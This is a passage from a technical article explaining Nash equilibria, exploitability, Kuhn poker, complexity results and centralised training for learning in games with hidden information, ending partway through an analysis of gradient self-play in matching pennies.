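# Learning Nash equilibria in games with hidden information, and the role of centralised training

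## What does it mean to solve a game with hidden information?

In a game with hidden information, the players know different things while they play. A poker player holds cards that nobody else can see. In a strategy video game, fog hides most of the map. Robots playing football can see where the ball is but not what the other robots are about to do. Each player has to act on its own private record of what it has observed.

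Solving a game with hidden information usually means finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of independent policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own policy. A computer can work out an equilibrium for a small game from the rules, but for a large game, researchers train the policies by having them play. Whoever runs the training controls the simulator and can see every hand of cards, although the players won't be able to when they play for real. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) uses this extra information during training to produce policies that don't need it later. What CTDE can achieve depends on what counts as a solution.

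### The parts of the game

Machine-learning researchers mostly work with the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), a game in stages whose state changes with the players' joint action and in which each player receives only its own observation. The table follows the definition in the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) and applies it to matching pennies, a very small game used in most of the examples. In this version, the hider lays down a coin heads or tails up, and then the guesser lays down another. The guesser wins 1 from the hider if the coins match and pays the hider 1 if they differ.

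| Part | Definition | In matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Players | A finite set, numbered 1 to n | The hider and the guesser |
| States | A finite set, some of which end the game | No coin down; heads down; tails down; game over |
| Actions | A finite set for each player; one choice from each player makes a joint action | Heads or tails for the player whose turn it is, a dummy move for the other |
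| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action | The hider's choice fixes the next state; the guesser's choice ends the game |
| Observations | For each player, the probability of each observation, given the new state and the joint action that led to it | The guesser receives a blank or, in an open version of the game, a view of the coin |
| Rewards | A number for each player at each stage | +1 to the guesser for a match and −1 otherwise; the reverse for the hider |
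| Start and horizon | A distribution over first states, and either a maximum number of stages or a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards | No coin down; two stages |

A player in this loop never sees the state, so it acts on its history, which consists of the observations it has received and the actions it has taken. A policy turns that history into a probability for each action. The latest observation alone is often not enough to choose the best action. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a robot that collects items on a grid and can see only the squares around it. Its best move may be towards an item that it passed a while ago and can no longer see.

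A single player can summarise the history as a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation. With several players this is much harder, because what a player should believe depends on how the others behave. In matching pennies, the guesser's belief that the coin shows heads is the probability that the hider plays heads, which the rules of the game do not specify.

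### From stages to a tree

Game theorists model the same situations with the extensive-form game, which is half a century older than the partially observable stochastic game (POSG). An extensive-form game is a tree of moves in which the positions that a player cannot tell apart are grouped together. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) shows how a POSG "unrolls" into such a tree.

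The game can be rewritten as a tree with one node for every possible sequence of states and joint actions from the start. Two routes to the same state become two nodes, so the tree is usually far bigger than the set of states. Players who move at the same time in the game choose one after another in the tree, learning nothing in between, and then chance draws the next state. For each player, an information set contains all the nodes at which that player's own history is the same. The player can't tell these nodes apart, so it must use the same action probabilities at each of them.

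Conversely, Kovařík and colleagues proved that every extensive-form game can be derived from a POSG if players forget nothing and the tree's nodes can be given consistent times, with the same time for all nodes in an information set. These conditions exclude few games that people care about. However, the classical tree records what a player knows only when that player is about to move, so it cannot show in general which facts are public, and quite different POSGs can produce the same tree.

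Matching pennies has a tiny game tree. The hider moves at the root, the guesser moves at one of two nodes, and the game can end in four ways.

Suppose first that the guesser can see the hider's coin. Then the guesser's two nodes are separate information sets, so the guesser can pick a different action at each. It copies the coin, and the hider always loses 1, even if it randomises.

If the coin is hidden, the two nodes form one information set, and the guesser must use the same strategy at both. Let p be the probability that the hider plays heads. Calling heads earns the guesser p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and calling tails earns 1 − 2p. A guesser who knows p takes the better of the two and earns |2p − 1|, which the hider can reduce to 0 only by setting p = ½. By the same argument, the guesser must also call heads and tails with equal probability, or a hider who knew the guesser's probabilities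 could profit. The value of the game is therefore 0. The moves and payoffs are the same as when the coin is visible, so merging the two nodes into one information set accounts for the whole drop in the guesser's expected payoff from 1 to 0.

### Perfect recall

A player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it has observed or done. In the game tree, this means that two nodes may share an information set only if the player passed through the same information sets and took the same actions on the way to both (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Imperfect-Recall Games*). A POSG player that remembers its whole history, including its own actions, always meets this condition.

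Perfect recall matters because a player can randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over complete plans, each of which specifies an action for every information set. The player draws one plan before the game starts and follows it throughout. With a behaviour policy, the player instead randomises independently at each information set it reaches. A mixed strategy seems more powerful, since it can correlate choices at different points of the game, but it takes far more numbers to describe. A player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans to assign probabilities to, while a behaviour policy for the same player needs ten numbers.

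Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, under perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour policy, one that leads to each outcome with the same probability whatever the other players do. A player therefore gains nothing from the larger size of a mixed strategy. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) restates the result and extends it to players who do not know that some moves exist. To construct the equivalent policy, each action at an information set is given the probability that a plan drawn from the mixed strategy contains it, conditional on the plan also containing the player's own earlier moves that lead there. The product of these conditional probabilities along any path through the tree is the probability that the plan contains all of the player's moves on that path. The construction uses perfect recall only to ensure that the player's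 earlier moves are the same for every node in an information set, since otherwise the conditional probability would not be well defined.

Machine learning research routinely relies on Kuhn's theorem, usually without mentioning it. A neural network that takes a history as input and outputs action probabilities is a behaviour policy. The theorem implies that restricting a player to behaviour policies loses no generality, as long as the network has the whole history.

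### Equilibrium, and how far a policy is from it

Write Uᵢ(π) for the total reward that player i can expect when everybody follows the joint policy π. A best response for player i is a policy that makes this as large as possible while the others' policies, π₋ᵢ, stay as they are. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if every player is already playing a best response:

Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every player i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ.

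In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. Learning algorithms nearly always aim for this looser target, but an ε-Nash equilibrium need not be close to a Nash equilibrium, as an example from Albrecht and colleagues shows. Player 1 chooses A or B, and player 2 chooses C or D. The pair (A, C) gives each player 100, (A, D) gives each 0, (B, C) gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 2, and (B, D) gives each 1. The only Nash equilibrium is (A, C). At (B, D), player 1 would lose by switching and player 2 would gain only 1, so (B, D) is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 1, and it would remain one if the 100s were replaced by millions.

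Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently. A correlated equilibrium drops that requirement and allows a shared random signal. The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to stay on course or swerve. If both stay, both get 0. If only one stays, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both swerve, each gets 6. The game has two asymmetric Nash equilibria, worth 7 to one driver and 2 to the other, and a symmetric one worth about 4.67 to each. Suppose instead that a trusted device picks one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability and tells each driver only their own action. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to stay or swerve, so obeying is worth 4 on average and disobeying 3.5. A driver told to stay knows that the other will swerve, so obeying is worth 7 and disobeying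 6. Both drivers therefore do best to obey, which gives each an expected payoff of 5.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is even weaker. Each player must decide whether to follow the device before seeing its recommendation, and a player who doesn't follow it must make a fixed choice instead. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Games with many stages have more versions of these definitions, since the device might recommend one action at a time or a whole policy at the start, and it might or might not stop making recommendations after a player disobeys.

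To measure how far a joint policy is from a Nash equilibrium, researchers use exploitability, the average over the n players of what each could gain by switching to a best response:

Expl(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over π′ᵢ of Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(π) ].

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If the guesser in hidden matching pennies mixes evenly but the hider plays heads 60% of the time, the guesser could gain 0.2 by always calling heads and the hider could gain nothing, so the exploitability is 0.1. Because exploitability is an average, it can be low even when one player could gain much more by deviating. An ε-Nash equilibrium has exploitability of at most ε, but exploitability of ε guarantees only that no player can gain more than nε, where n is the number of players (*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

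*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for not judging a policy by its wins against a few good opponents. A brittle policy can score well by learning those opponents' particular flaws, yet remain easy for others to exploit. The worst-case opponent in the formula avoids this problem because it exploits whatever weaknesses the policy has. Using this measure requires computing best responses, which the study did exactly, by linear programming.

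### What an equilibrium is worth

What counts as a solution depends on how the players' rewards relate to each other. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero. In a common-reward game, all players receive the same reward. A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) with a common reward is also called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). General-sum games put no restriction on the rewards.

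Nash equilibrium is an especially good goal in two-player zero-sum games. Player 1 can guarantee itself max min U₁, the maximum over its own policies of the minimum over its opponent's, by choosing the policy with the best worst case. Player 2 can hold it down to min max U₁. In finite games with perfect recall, these two numbers are equal and are called the minimax value of the game. The Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of policies that secure this value for both sides. A player that uses its policy from any equilibrium therefore gets at least its minimax value on average, whatever its opponent does. This holds even if it announces its policy in advance, or if the two players have found different equilibria.

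Exploitability is also simpler in a two-player zero-sum game, where it is the amount a worst-case opponent would win on average if it played each role half the time (*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, 2025). When exploitability is zero, no opponent can do better than tie on average. The paper also observes that in complex games, strategies with low but positive exploitability tend to beat opponents reliably.

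An equilibrium policy is not necessarily the most profitable one. Against a hider who always plays heads, a guesser who mixes evenly still only breaks even on average. The equilibrium policy guarantees that a player won't lose on average, but a player who is confident of the opponent's weakness may prefer to risk exploiting it.

In common-reward games the natural goal is the highest return. A best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, but many equilibria are bad. If two players each earn 10 for choosing the same one of two actions and nothing otherwise, it is an equilibrium for both to choose by coin toss, with an expected return of 5, because both actions are equally good against a player who chooses at random. In general-sum games even the only equilibrium can be poor. The equilibrium in Albrecht and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players −3, although another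 outcome would give both −1. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games also doesn't extend to zero-sum games with more players, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no moves and whose reward is minus the sum of the other two players' rewards.

### When an equilibrium exists

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many plans has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. A finite POSG with a finite horizon unrolls into a finite tree, a finite tree allows finitely many plans, and Kuhn's theorem turns the mixed strategies back into behaviour policies. So with perfect recall an equilibrium always exists. (Finding it is another matter, with fast algorithms known only for the two-player zero-sum case.)

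An infinitely long game whose rewards are discounted by a factor γ at each stage can be approximated by stopping it after T stages. If rewards lie between −R and R, the discounted rewards after stage T add up to at most γᵀR/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so an equilibrium of the shortened game is an ε-Nash equilibrium of the full game, with ε at most twice that amount. For γ = 0.99 and R = 1, slightly under 1,000 stages are enough to bring ε down to 0.01.

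The guarantee no longer holds if players can forget their own earlier choices. Suppose the hider in matching pennies has to write its choice on two slips of paper, and cannot remember the first when it writes the second. If the slips disagree, the hider loses 1. Otherwise the game goes on as before, with the coin hidden. The guesser calls heads with probability q.

- If q is below ½, the hider's only best response is heads on both slips. Against that, the guesser should call heads every time, so q was wrong.
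- If q is above ½, the same thing happens with tails.
- If q is exactly ½, the hider should still write the same thing on both slips with certainty, because any randomising risks a mismatch. But q = ½ is not a best response to a hider who is certain to write heads, or certain to write tails.

That covers every case, so the game has no equilibrium. It has no minimax value either, because the most the hider can guarantee itself is −½, by tossing a fair coin for each slip, while the guesser cannot hold the hider's payoff below 0. A hider with a memory would write heads twice half the time and tails twice the other half, and break even.

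This is a coin version of what Tewolde and colleagues call the forgetful penalty shoot-out, in which a footballer picks a side before the whistle and again at the kick. They point out that mixed strategies would restore the equilibrium, but that drawing one plan at random and using it at both moments is a form of memory.

The same thing happens in POSGs that never end. Dickens, Broda and Russo (2010), in *The Dynamics of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built one with four states and a single observation that never changes. They allowed only policies that react to that observation alone, and they ruled out deterministic policies, a restriction that the coin example does not need. The game has an equilibrium in which both players mix evenly, but it has none if the two players' rewards are swapped. In a game without an equilibrium, a learning algorithm has no equilibrium to converge to,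 and the players can only keep adapting to each other.

A neural network that reads only the latest observation is a memoryless player, so the existence theorem does not cover it. The usual remedy is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the history from stage to stage, though the summary may still leave out something that matters. Sometimes the forgetting is deliberate. Tewolde and colleagues note that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em simplified the game by discarding unimportant parts of the past. A team whose members cannot talk to each other also behaves like a single forgetful player, since each member acts without knowing what the others have seen.

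### How the policies learn

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters φ of a network that outputs action probabilities. They follow the direction in which expected reward J rises fastest, which is proportional to the average of Q(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h; φ) over the histories h and actions a that come up in play. Here Q(h, a) is the expected reward after taking action a at history h, so the update makes each action more probable in proportion to how well things go after it. The simplest version replaces Q(h, a) with the total reward that actually followed, which is correct on average but very noisy. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward V(h), and update the policy (the "actor") with r + γV(h′) − V(h), where r is the immediate reward and h′ the next history. If the result is positive, the action turned out better than expected, and it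 becomes more likely. This reduces the noise but adds some bias while the critic is still inaccurate. Policy gradients suit hidden-information games because the network can represent any mixture of actions, whereas methods that learn a value for each action and then take the highest end up with a deterministic policy, which makes a hider easy to find.

Self-play means training policies on games played among the policies being trained. Albrecht and colleagues separate two uses of the word. In the first, each player has its own policy and all of them run the same learning algorithm. In the second, a single policy plays against copies of itself, as in TD-Gammon, the program with which Gerald Tesauro reached champion level at backgammon in the early 1990s. A single policy can learn much faster because it gets experience from every player's position, but it needs a game in which the roles are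 symmetrical. In both cases the opponents improve along with the learner, so nobody has to supply a strong one. But the learner has to keep adapting as its opponents change, and in a game like matching pennies the policies can cycle.

CTDE lies between two simpler arrangements, which *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes. In one, a central controller uses everyone's information in both training and play, which makes sense only if the players are on the same side. In the other, each player learns and acts on its own information throughout. In CTDE, training can use any information, but each player must act on its own. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), player i follows a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) based on its own observations, while a centralised critic can estimate V(s) from the true state, or Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) from the state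 and everyone's actions. The players don't need the critic once training ends. The term CTDE is loose, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, and covers any training that uses information the players will lack when they act, such as the hidden state or the other players' policies.

Suppose the guesser in hidden matching pennies is trained with a critic that can see the coin. The critic rates a call of heads at +1 when the coin shows heads and −1 when it shows tails. The guesser's policy cannot see the coin, so it cannot respond to these ratings separately. Over many games they average out to 2p − 1, where p is the probability of heads, and this is exactly what calling heads is worth to a player who cannot see the coin. The guesser is therefore still learning to play the game with hidden information. If the policy itself took the coin as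 an input, it would learn to copy the coin and would not learn how to play when the coin is hidden.

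## How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

In a game without hidden information, such as chess, a computer can in principle work backwards from the end. It starts with the positions one move from the end, picks the best move in each and records what the position is worth. It then uses those values to do the same for the positions one move earlier. This works because the value of a chess position doesn't depend on how the players reached it, whereas in a game with hidden information it often does.

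### Why working backwards fails

Harold Kuhn, who proved the theorem on behaviour policies, published a tiny poker game in 1950 that shows the problem. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 into the pot and receive one card. The first player either bets 1 more or checks (passes without betting). After a bet, the second player either calls by also paying 1, or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player may bet, and then the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

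Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses 1, while calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. The first player was equally likely to be dealt either card, but the bet is evidence about which one they hold. If they bet with the jack with probability j and with the king with probability k, then by Bayes' rule the probability that they hold the king is k/(k + j).

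- If the first player bets the king three times as often as the jack, the queen's holder should put 3/4 on the king. Calling is then worth ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 2 = −1, the same as folding.
- If the first player never bluffs with the jack, the figure is 1, and the queen should fold.
- If the first player always bets both cards, the figure is ½. Calling breaks even on average, so the queen should call.

The player holding the queen sees the same card, pot and bet in all three cases, so this information set has no single value. To work backwards, the computer would need to know j and k, which belong to an earlier decision. But the first player can't choose j sensibly without knowing how often the second player will call with the queen. If the second player calls with probability c when holding the queen, and always calls with the king, then betting the jack is worth −½ − 3c/2. Checking and giving up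 is worth −1, so bluffing is better when c is below ⅓ and worse when c is above it.

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing how often they bet or call. The first player bets with the king three times as often as with the jack, which makes a second player holding the queen indifferent between calling and folding. The second player calls with the queen a third of the time, which makes a first player holding the jack indifferent between betting and checking.

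Even the correct belief isn't enough to solve the end of the game separately. When the second player holds the queen and believes the first player has the king with probability 3/4, always folding and always calling are both best responses, but neither is part of an equilibrium. If the second player always folded the queen, for example, the first player should bluff with every jack.

A single player that cannot see the full state avoids this difficulty by working backwards over beliefs about the state instead of over positions, because no other player's policy affects what it should believe.

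### Solving the whole tree at once

Solving for all the decisions together avoids this problem. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is a linear program, where fast algorithms can maximise a linear quantity under linear constraints. The simplest version lists every complete plan for each player. In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions each, so each has 2⁶ = 64 plans and the payoff table has 4,096 entries. Each additional information set with two actions doubles a player's number of plans.

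Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel avoided this growth in the 1990s with the sequence form, which I. V. Romanovskii had already published in 1962. The sequence form gives each sequence of a player's moves a realisation weight, which is the product of the probabilities of those moves. If the first player has the king, the weights of "bet" and "check" add up to 1, and the weights of "check, then call" and "check, then fold" add up to the weight of "check". Each player in Kuhn poker has only 13 sequences, including the empty one, and the payoff table has 30 nonzero entries, one for each way the game can end.

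The weights make the problem linear. A player's chance of playing its part in reaching a given ending is a product of several probabilities, but it is only one weight. The queen's decision becomes linear too. Calling is better when k/(k + j) is below 3/4, which is the same as k < 3j, with no division and no explicit belief. In the linear program, a number v stands for what the first player expects to win from the deals in which it bets into a queen. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the constraints are:

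v ≤ (k + j)/6, if the queen folds

v ≤ (2k − 2j)/6, if the queen calls.

The tighter of the two inequalities corresponds to the second player's best response when holding the queen. The second player has six information sets, each with its own pair of inequalities, and the program chooses the first player's weights to maximise the sum of the six v's. The maximum is −1/18, so the first player loses about 0.056 a hand on average with best play. In longer games, the v of a later information set appears in the constraint for the earlier one that leads to it.

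Dividing each sequence's weight by the weight of the sequence before it turns the solution back into an ordinary behaviour policy. This step needs perfect recall for the same reason that Kuhn's theorem does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) collects the complexity results. With perfect recall, the program's size is proportional to the size of the tree, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that, without perfect recall, even deciding whether a player can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard.

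### The tree is the problem

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game tree can still be too slow, because the tree can be far larger than the rules that generate it. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) gives an example with two states, two actions and two observations. Each stage adds one of four combinations of observation and action to the player's history, so a game of H stages has 4ᴴ⁻¹ histories before the last stage. That is about a million for 11 stages, 1.1 trillion for 21, and more than 10¹⁸ for 31, although the rules would still fit on a page.

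So the same problem can look easy or intractable depending on whether we compare the computation it needs with the size of the game tree or with the length of the rules. The table shows both measures for games whose horizon is no longer than the number of states. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

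| Problem | Cost in the size of the tree | Cost in the size of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for one player with a hidden state | Polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| Best joint policy for a team with a common reward | NP-hard | NEXP-complete |
| Equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall | Polynomial, by linear programming | At most exponential time |
| Equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game | PPAD-hard | At least PPAD-hard |

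PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The single-player problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), is in PSPACE because the computer can go through the tree of histories one branch at a time. It computes the value of one history, passes that value up the tree, and reuses the memory for the next.

A computer can't work out a team's best policies one history at a time, because the best action after one player's history depends on what its teammates do after all the histories they might have, and their best actions depend on that player's policy. The computer has to consider whole policies, which are exponentially long. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution of exponential length in exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of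 Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that finding the best policies for a team of two or more, the Dec-POMDP problem, is NEXP-complete.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Competition adds complexity* gives a simplified version of the proof, which turns a tiling puzzle into a game. For example, the puzzle might be to fill a grid of 2²⁰ by 2²⁰ squares, given a list of which tiles may lie next to each other. In the game, each of two teammates sees the coordinates of a square, bit by bit, and then names a tile. Sometimes both receive the same square and must name the same tile. At other times they receive neighbouring squares, and their tiles must fit together. Neither player can tell which test is under way, so the only safe plan is for both to answer from the same correct tiling of the entire grid. The penalty for a mistake outweighs all the successes put together, so the team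 can expect a positive reward exactly when a correct tiling exists. Each player sees only 40 informative bits, but their plan must cover 1.1 trillion squares.

This hardness is unconditional, because NEXP provably contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved the same of PSPACE. Garrido-Merchán lists the question of whether a good enough policy exists as undecidable when the horizon is infinite, even for one player.

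Central training doesn't get around these results. They already assume that whoever computes the policies knows the complete rules, including how the hidden state changes, and a trainer with full access to a simulator knows no more. The problem is hard because the policies must work on separate histories. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that the team problem is easier, only NP-complete, if each player reacts only to its latest observation, because such policies are short enough to write down and check quickly. But players without memory may do worse, and in games with opposed interests they may have no equilibrium at all.

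A game between two opponents is easier to solve than one for two teammates. A computer can solve a two-player zero-sum game in exponential time by unrolling the exponentially large game tree and running a linear program on it. The team problem takes more than exponential time unless EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, equals NEXP, which most researchers doubt. The team problem is harder because each opponent has perfect recall, but a team treated as a single player does not.

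The difficulties combine when two teams compete. Goldsmith and Mundhenk ask whether one team has policies that earn each of its members a positive reward whatever the other team does. They show that this problem is in NEXPᴺᴾ, the class of problems that can be solved in nondeterministic exponential time with the help of an instant solver for NP problems. An algorithm can guess policies for the first team, then use the solver to check whether the other team can leave any member without a positive reward. They also prove that the problem is complete for this class when each team has at least two players. Allen, in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, proves completeness for the same class under one definition of rational competition.

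Goldsmith and Mundhenk's question is about deterministic policies, so answering it is different from finding an equilibrium. In hidden matching pennies, neither side has a deterministic policy that wins against every reply, but each has a randomised equilibrium policy.

### When interests are not opposed

The linear program relies on the second player minimising exactly what the first player maximises. In a general-sum game, each player's policy has to be a best response under that player's own payoffs, and no single linear objective captures both conditions. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel extended the sequence form to two-player general-sum games in 1996, but they used Carlton Lemke's algorithm, which can take exponential time.

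Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete, even when the game is just a table of payoffs with one simultaneous move. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists. It describes this difficulty better than the usual classes of yes-or-no problems do, since the answer to "does an equilibrium exist?" is always yes. In PPAD's standard problem, a computer receives one end of a path in an enormous network made up only of separate paths and loops. The path must have another end, but following it there may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a fast general shortcut. A payoff table is a one-stage partially observable stochastic game (POSG), so games with hidden information are at least as hard.

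Even an approximate equilibrium can be hard to find. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, any joint policy is a 1-Nash equilibrium. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best polynomial-time methods guarantee an ε of about 0.31 for two players and about 0.5 for three. They prove that for any ε below 1, even 0.99, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes roughly N^(log N) time, where N is the size of the payoff table. For N = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps.

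The result assumes PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that the path problem takes close to exponential time. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude reported refutations of a better-known hypothesis of this kind, about the logic problem 3-SAT, but Deng and colleagues explain that PPAD-ETH already allows for speedups of that size. Treating any PPAD-hard problem as intractable also presupposes that P and NP differ. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026) that the hundreds of proofs OpenAI released in October 2026 bring that question no closer to an answer.

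Finding a Nash equilibrium is also hard in zero-sum games with more than two players. Any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player who has no moves and whose payoff offsets the other two, so three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard as general two-player games. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in zero-sum games between two teams of two, at least when ε has to shrink as the game grows.

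Correlated equilibria are easier to find than Nash equilibria in a payoff table, where a linear program suffices. In a game tree, there are exponentially many complete plans that a correlating device could recommend. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, prove that finding such an equilibrium is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, and that it is equally hard if the number of joint plans the device may mix is at most quadratic in the size of the game. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete for polytope games, a broader class in which each player picks a point in a flat-sided region.

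Even without hidden information, finding an equilibrium in a long game can be hard. Garrido-Merchán cites a proof by Daskalakis and colleagues that approximating a coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in two-player turn-based games if the policies may depend only on the current state. The proof assumed the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) now includes a proof of that conjecture by an internal OpenAI model. Policies that may also change with time avoid this difficulty, and Daskalakis and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for learning them.

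### Learning the rules from few games

So far the rules were known, and difficulty was measured only in computing time. If the trainer has to discover the rules by having the policies play, the number of games matters too. An algorithm that needs few games can still need a lot of computing time, and vice versa.

In the worst case, the number of games a learner must play is also exponential, even with a single player. For example, a lock with two buttons might open only after the right sequence of 30 presses and give no sign of progress on the way. The observations carry no information about the hidden state, so the learner can do little except try the sequences, of which there are about a billion.

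Liu and colleagues exclude such games with the weakly revealing condition. Each stage has a matrix with one column per hidden state, which gives the probabilities of the players' joint observations in that state. The condition requires the smallest of the matrix's S singular values, where S is the number of states, to be at least some α > 0. This means that if two distributions over states differ, the distributions of observations they produce must differ by at least α times as much. For example, if the hidden state is a coin's face and a sensor reads it correctly with probability q, the smallest singular value is |2q − 1|. This is 0.8 for a sensor that is right 90% of the time, 0.02 for one that is right 51% of the time, and 0 for one that is right 50% of the time.

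Only the joint observations have to be informative. The guesser in hidden matching pennies sees nothing, but the game can still meet the condition if the hider sees its own coin. When there are fewer joint observations than states, a weaker version of the condition applies to several consecutive stages taken together.

The algorithm, Optimistic Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Equilibria, is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) in a pure form. The trainer pools everybody's observations and actions, though it never sees the state, and when the target is a Nash equilibrium it produces independent policies that each need only one player's history. Liu and colleagues repeat four steps:

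1. Keep every model of the game that explains the records so far nearly as well as the best-fitting model does.
2. For each player and each combination of deterministic policies, find the highest expected reward that any of these models allows.
3. Treat those optimistic rewards as the payoff table of a one-move game, and compute an equilibrium of it.
4. Play one game with the resulting policies, add the record to the data, and discard the models that no longer fit.

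At the end, the trainer picks one of the joint policies at random from all the rounds.

The proof relies on this optimism. With high probability, the true model is always among those kept, so the table never underestimates the value of a deviation. In the table, no deviation beats the equilibrium policy, so a player's real gain from deviating is at most the amount by which the table overestimates that policy's reward. If the overestimate is large, some surviving model makes poor predictions about play under this policy, and the new records are evidence against that model. The overestimate therefore can't stay large for long. Its average over K games shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes about four times as many games.

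The number of games is polynomial in the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations, the horizon, 1/α and 1/ε, but it can still be large. The bound is proportional to 1/α⁴, so replacing the 90% sensor with the 51% one multiplies it by about 2.5 million. The bound is also exponential in the number of players, since each extra player with two actions and two observations doubles the numbers of joint actions and joint observations. The guarantee requires the pooled records, because a player who learns only from its own observations can need exponentially many games even when α = 1.

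Liu and colleagues show that ordinary extensive-form games with perfect recall, such as poker, satisfy the condition with α = 1. They do this by treating each combination of the players' information sets as a state, so the number of states grows with the size of the game tree.

The computing time, however, grows very quickly with the number of stages. With two observations per stage, a deterministic policy for three stages has to specify an action for 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 sequences of observations. With two actions there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 such policies, so two players need a table of 268 million entries. For five stages, each player has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ policies. Each entry requires a search over all the surviving models, and in a general-sum game the trainer must then find a Nash equilibrium of the whole table, which is PPAD-hard.

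The optimistic likelihood method comes from a single-player algorithm introduced in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022), which left efficient computation as an open problem. Liu and colleagues noted that every algorithm then known to learn a large class of POMDPs needed more than polynomial time. The faster guarantees for several players require the further assumption that the players share enough information while they play.

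## Why does simple self-play cycle?

The simplest form of self-play gives every player a copy of a learning method designed for one player. Each copy treats the other players as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct only while the other policies stay fixed, which they don't when all the players are learning at once. In games with hidden information, the policies often cycle as each adapts to changes in the others.

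### Deterministic policies

Rock-paper-scissors has hidden information because neither player sees the other's choice before choosing. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. A learner that can't randomise has to play, say, rock in every game, and an opponent who knows this wins every game with paper. The other two actions are no better, so every pair of deterministic policies has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* makes this point against some methods that learn a value for each action.

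More training doesn't help if each new version learns to beat the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, the sequence runs rock, paper, scissors, rock, so the fourth version is identical to the first. Exploitability stays at 1 throughout, even though the training record looks like steady progress because each new version wins all its games against its predecessor.

### Gradient learners

Policy-gradient methods can represent mixed policies, but they still have trouble finding the right mix. Hidden matching pennies shows why. Let q be the probability that the guesser calls heads and p the probability that the hider plays heads, and measure both from the even mix by writing x = 2q − 1 and y = 2p − 1. Each number runs from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and the guesser's expected payoff is simply

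f(x, y) = xy.

The equilibrium is x = y = 0. The guesser wants to increase xy, which has slope y in the x direction. The hider wants to decrease it, and its slope in the y direction is x. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the new values are

x + ηy for the guesser, and y − ηx for the hider.

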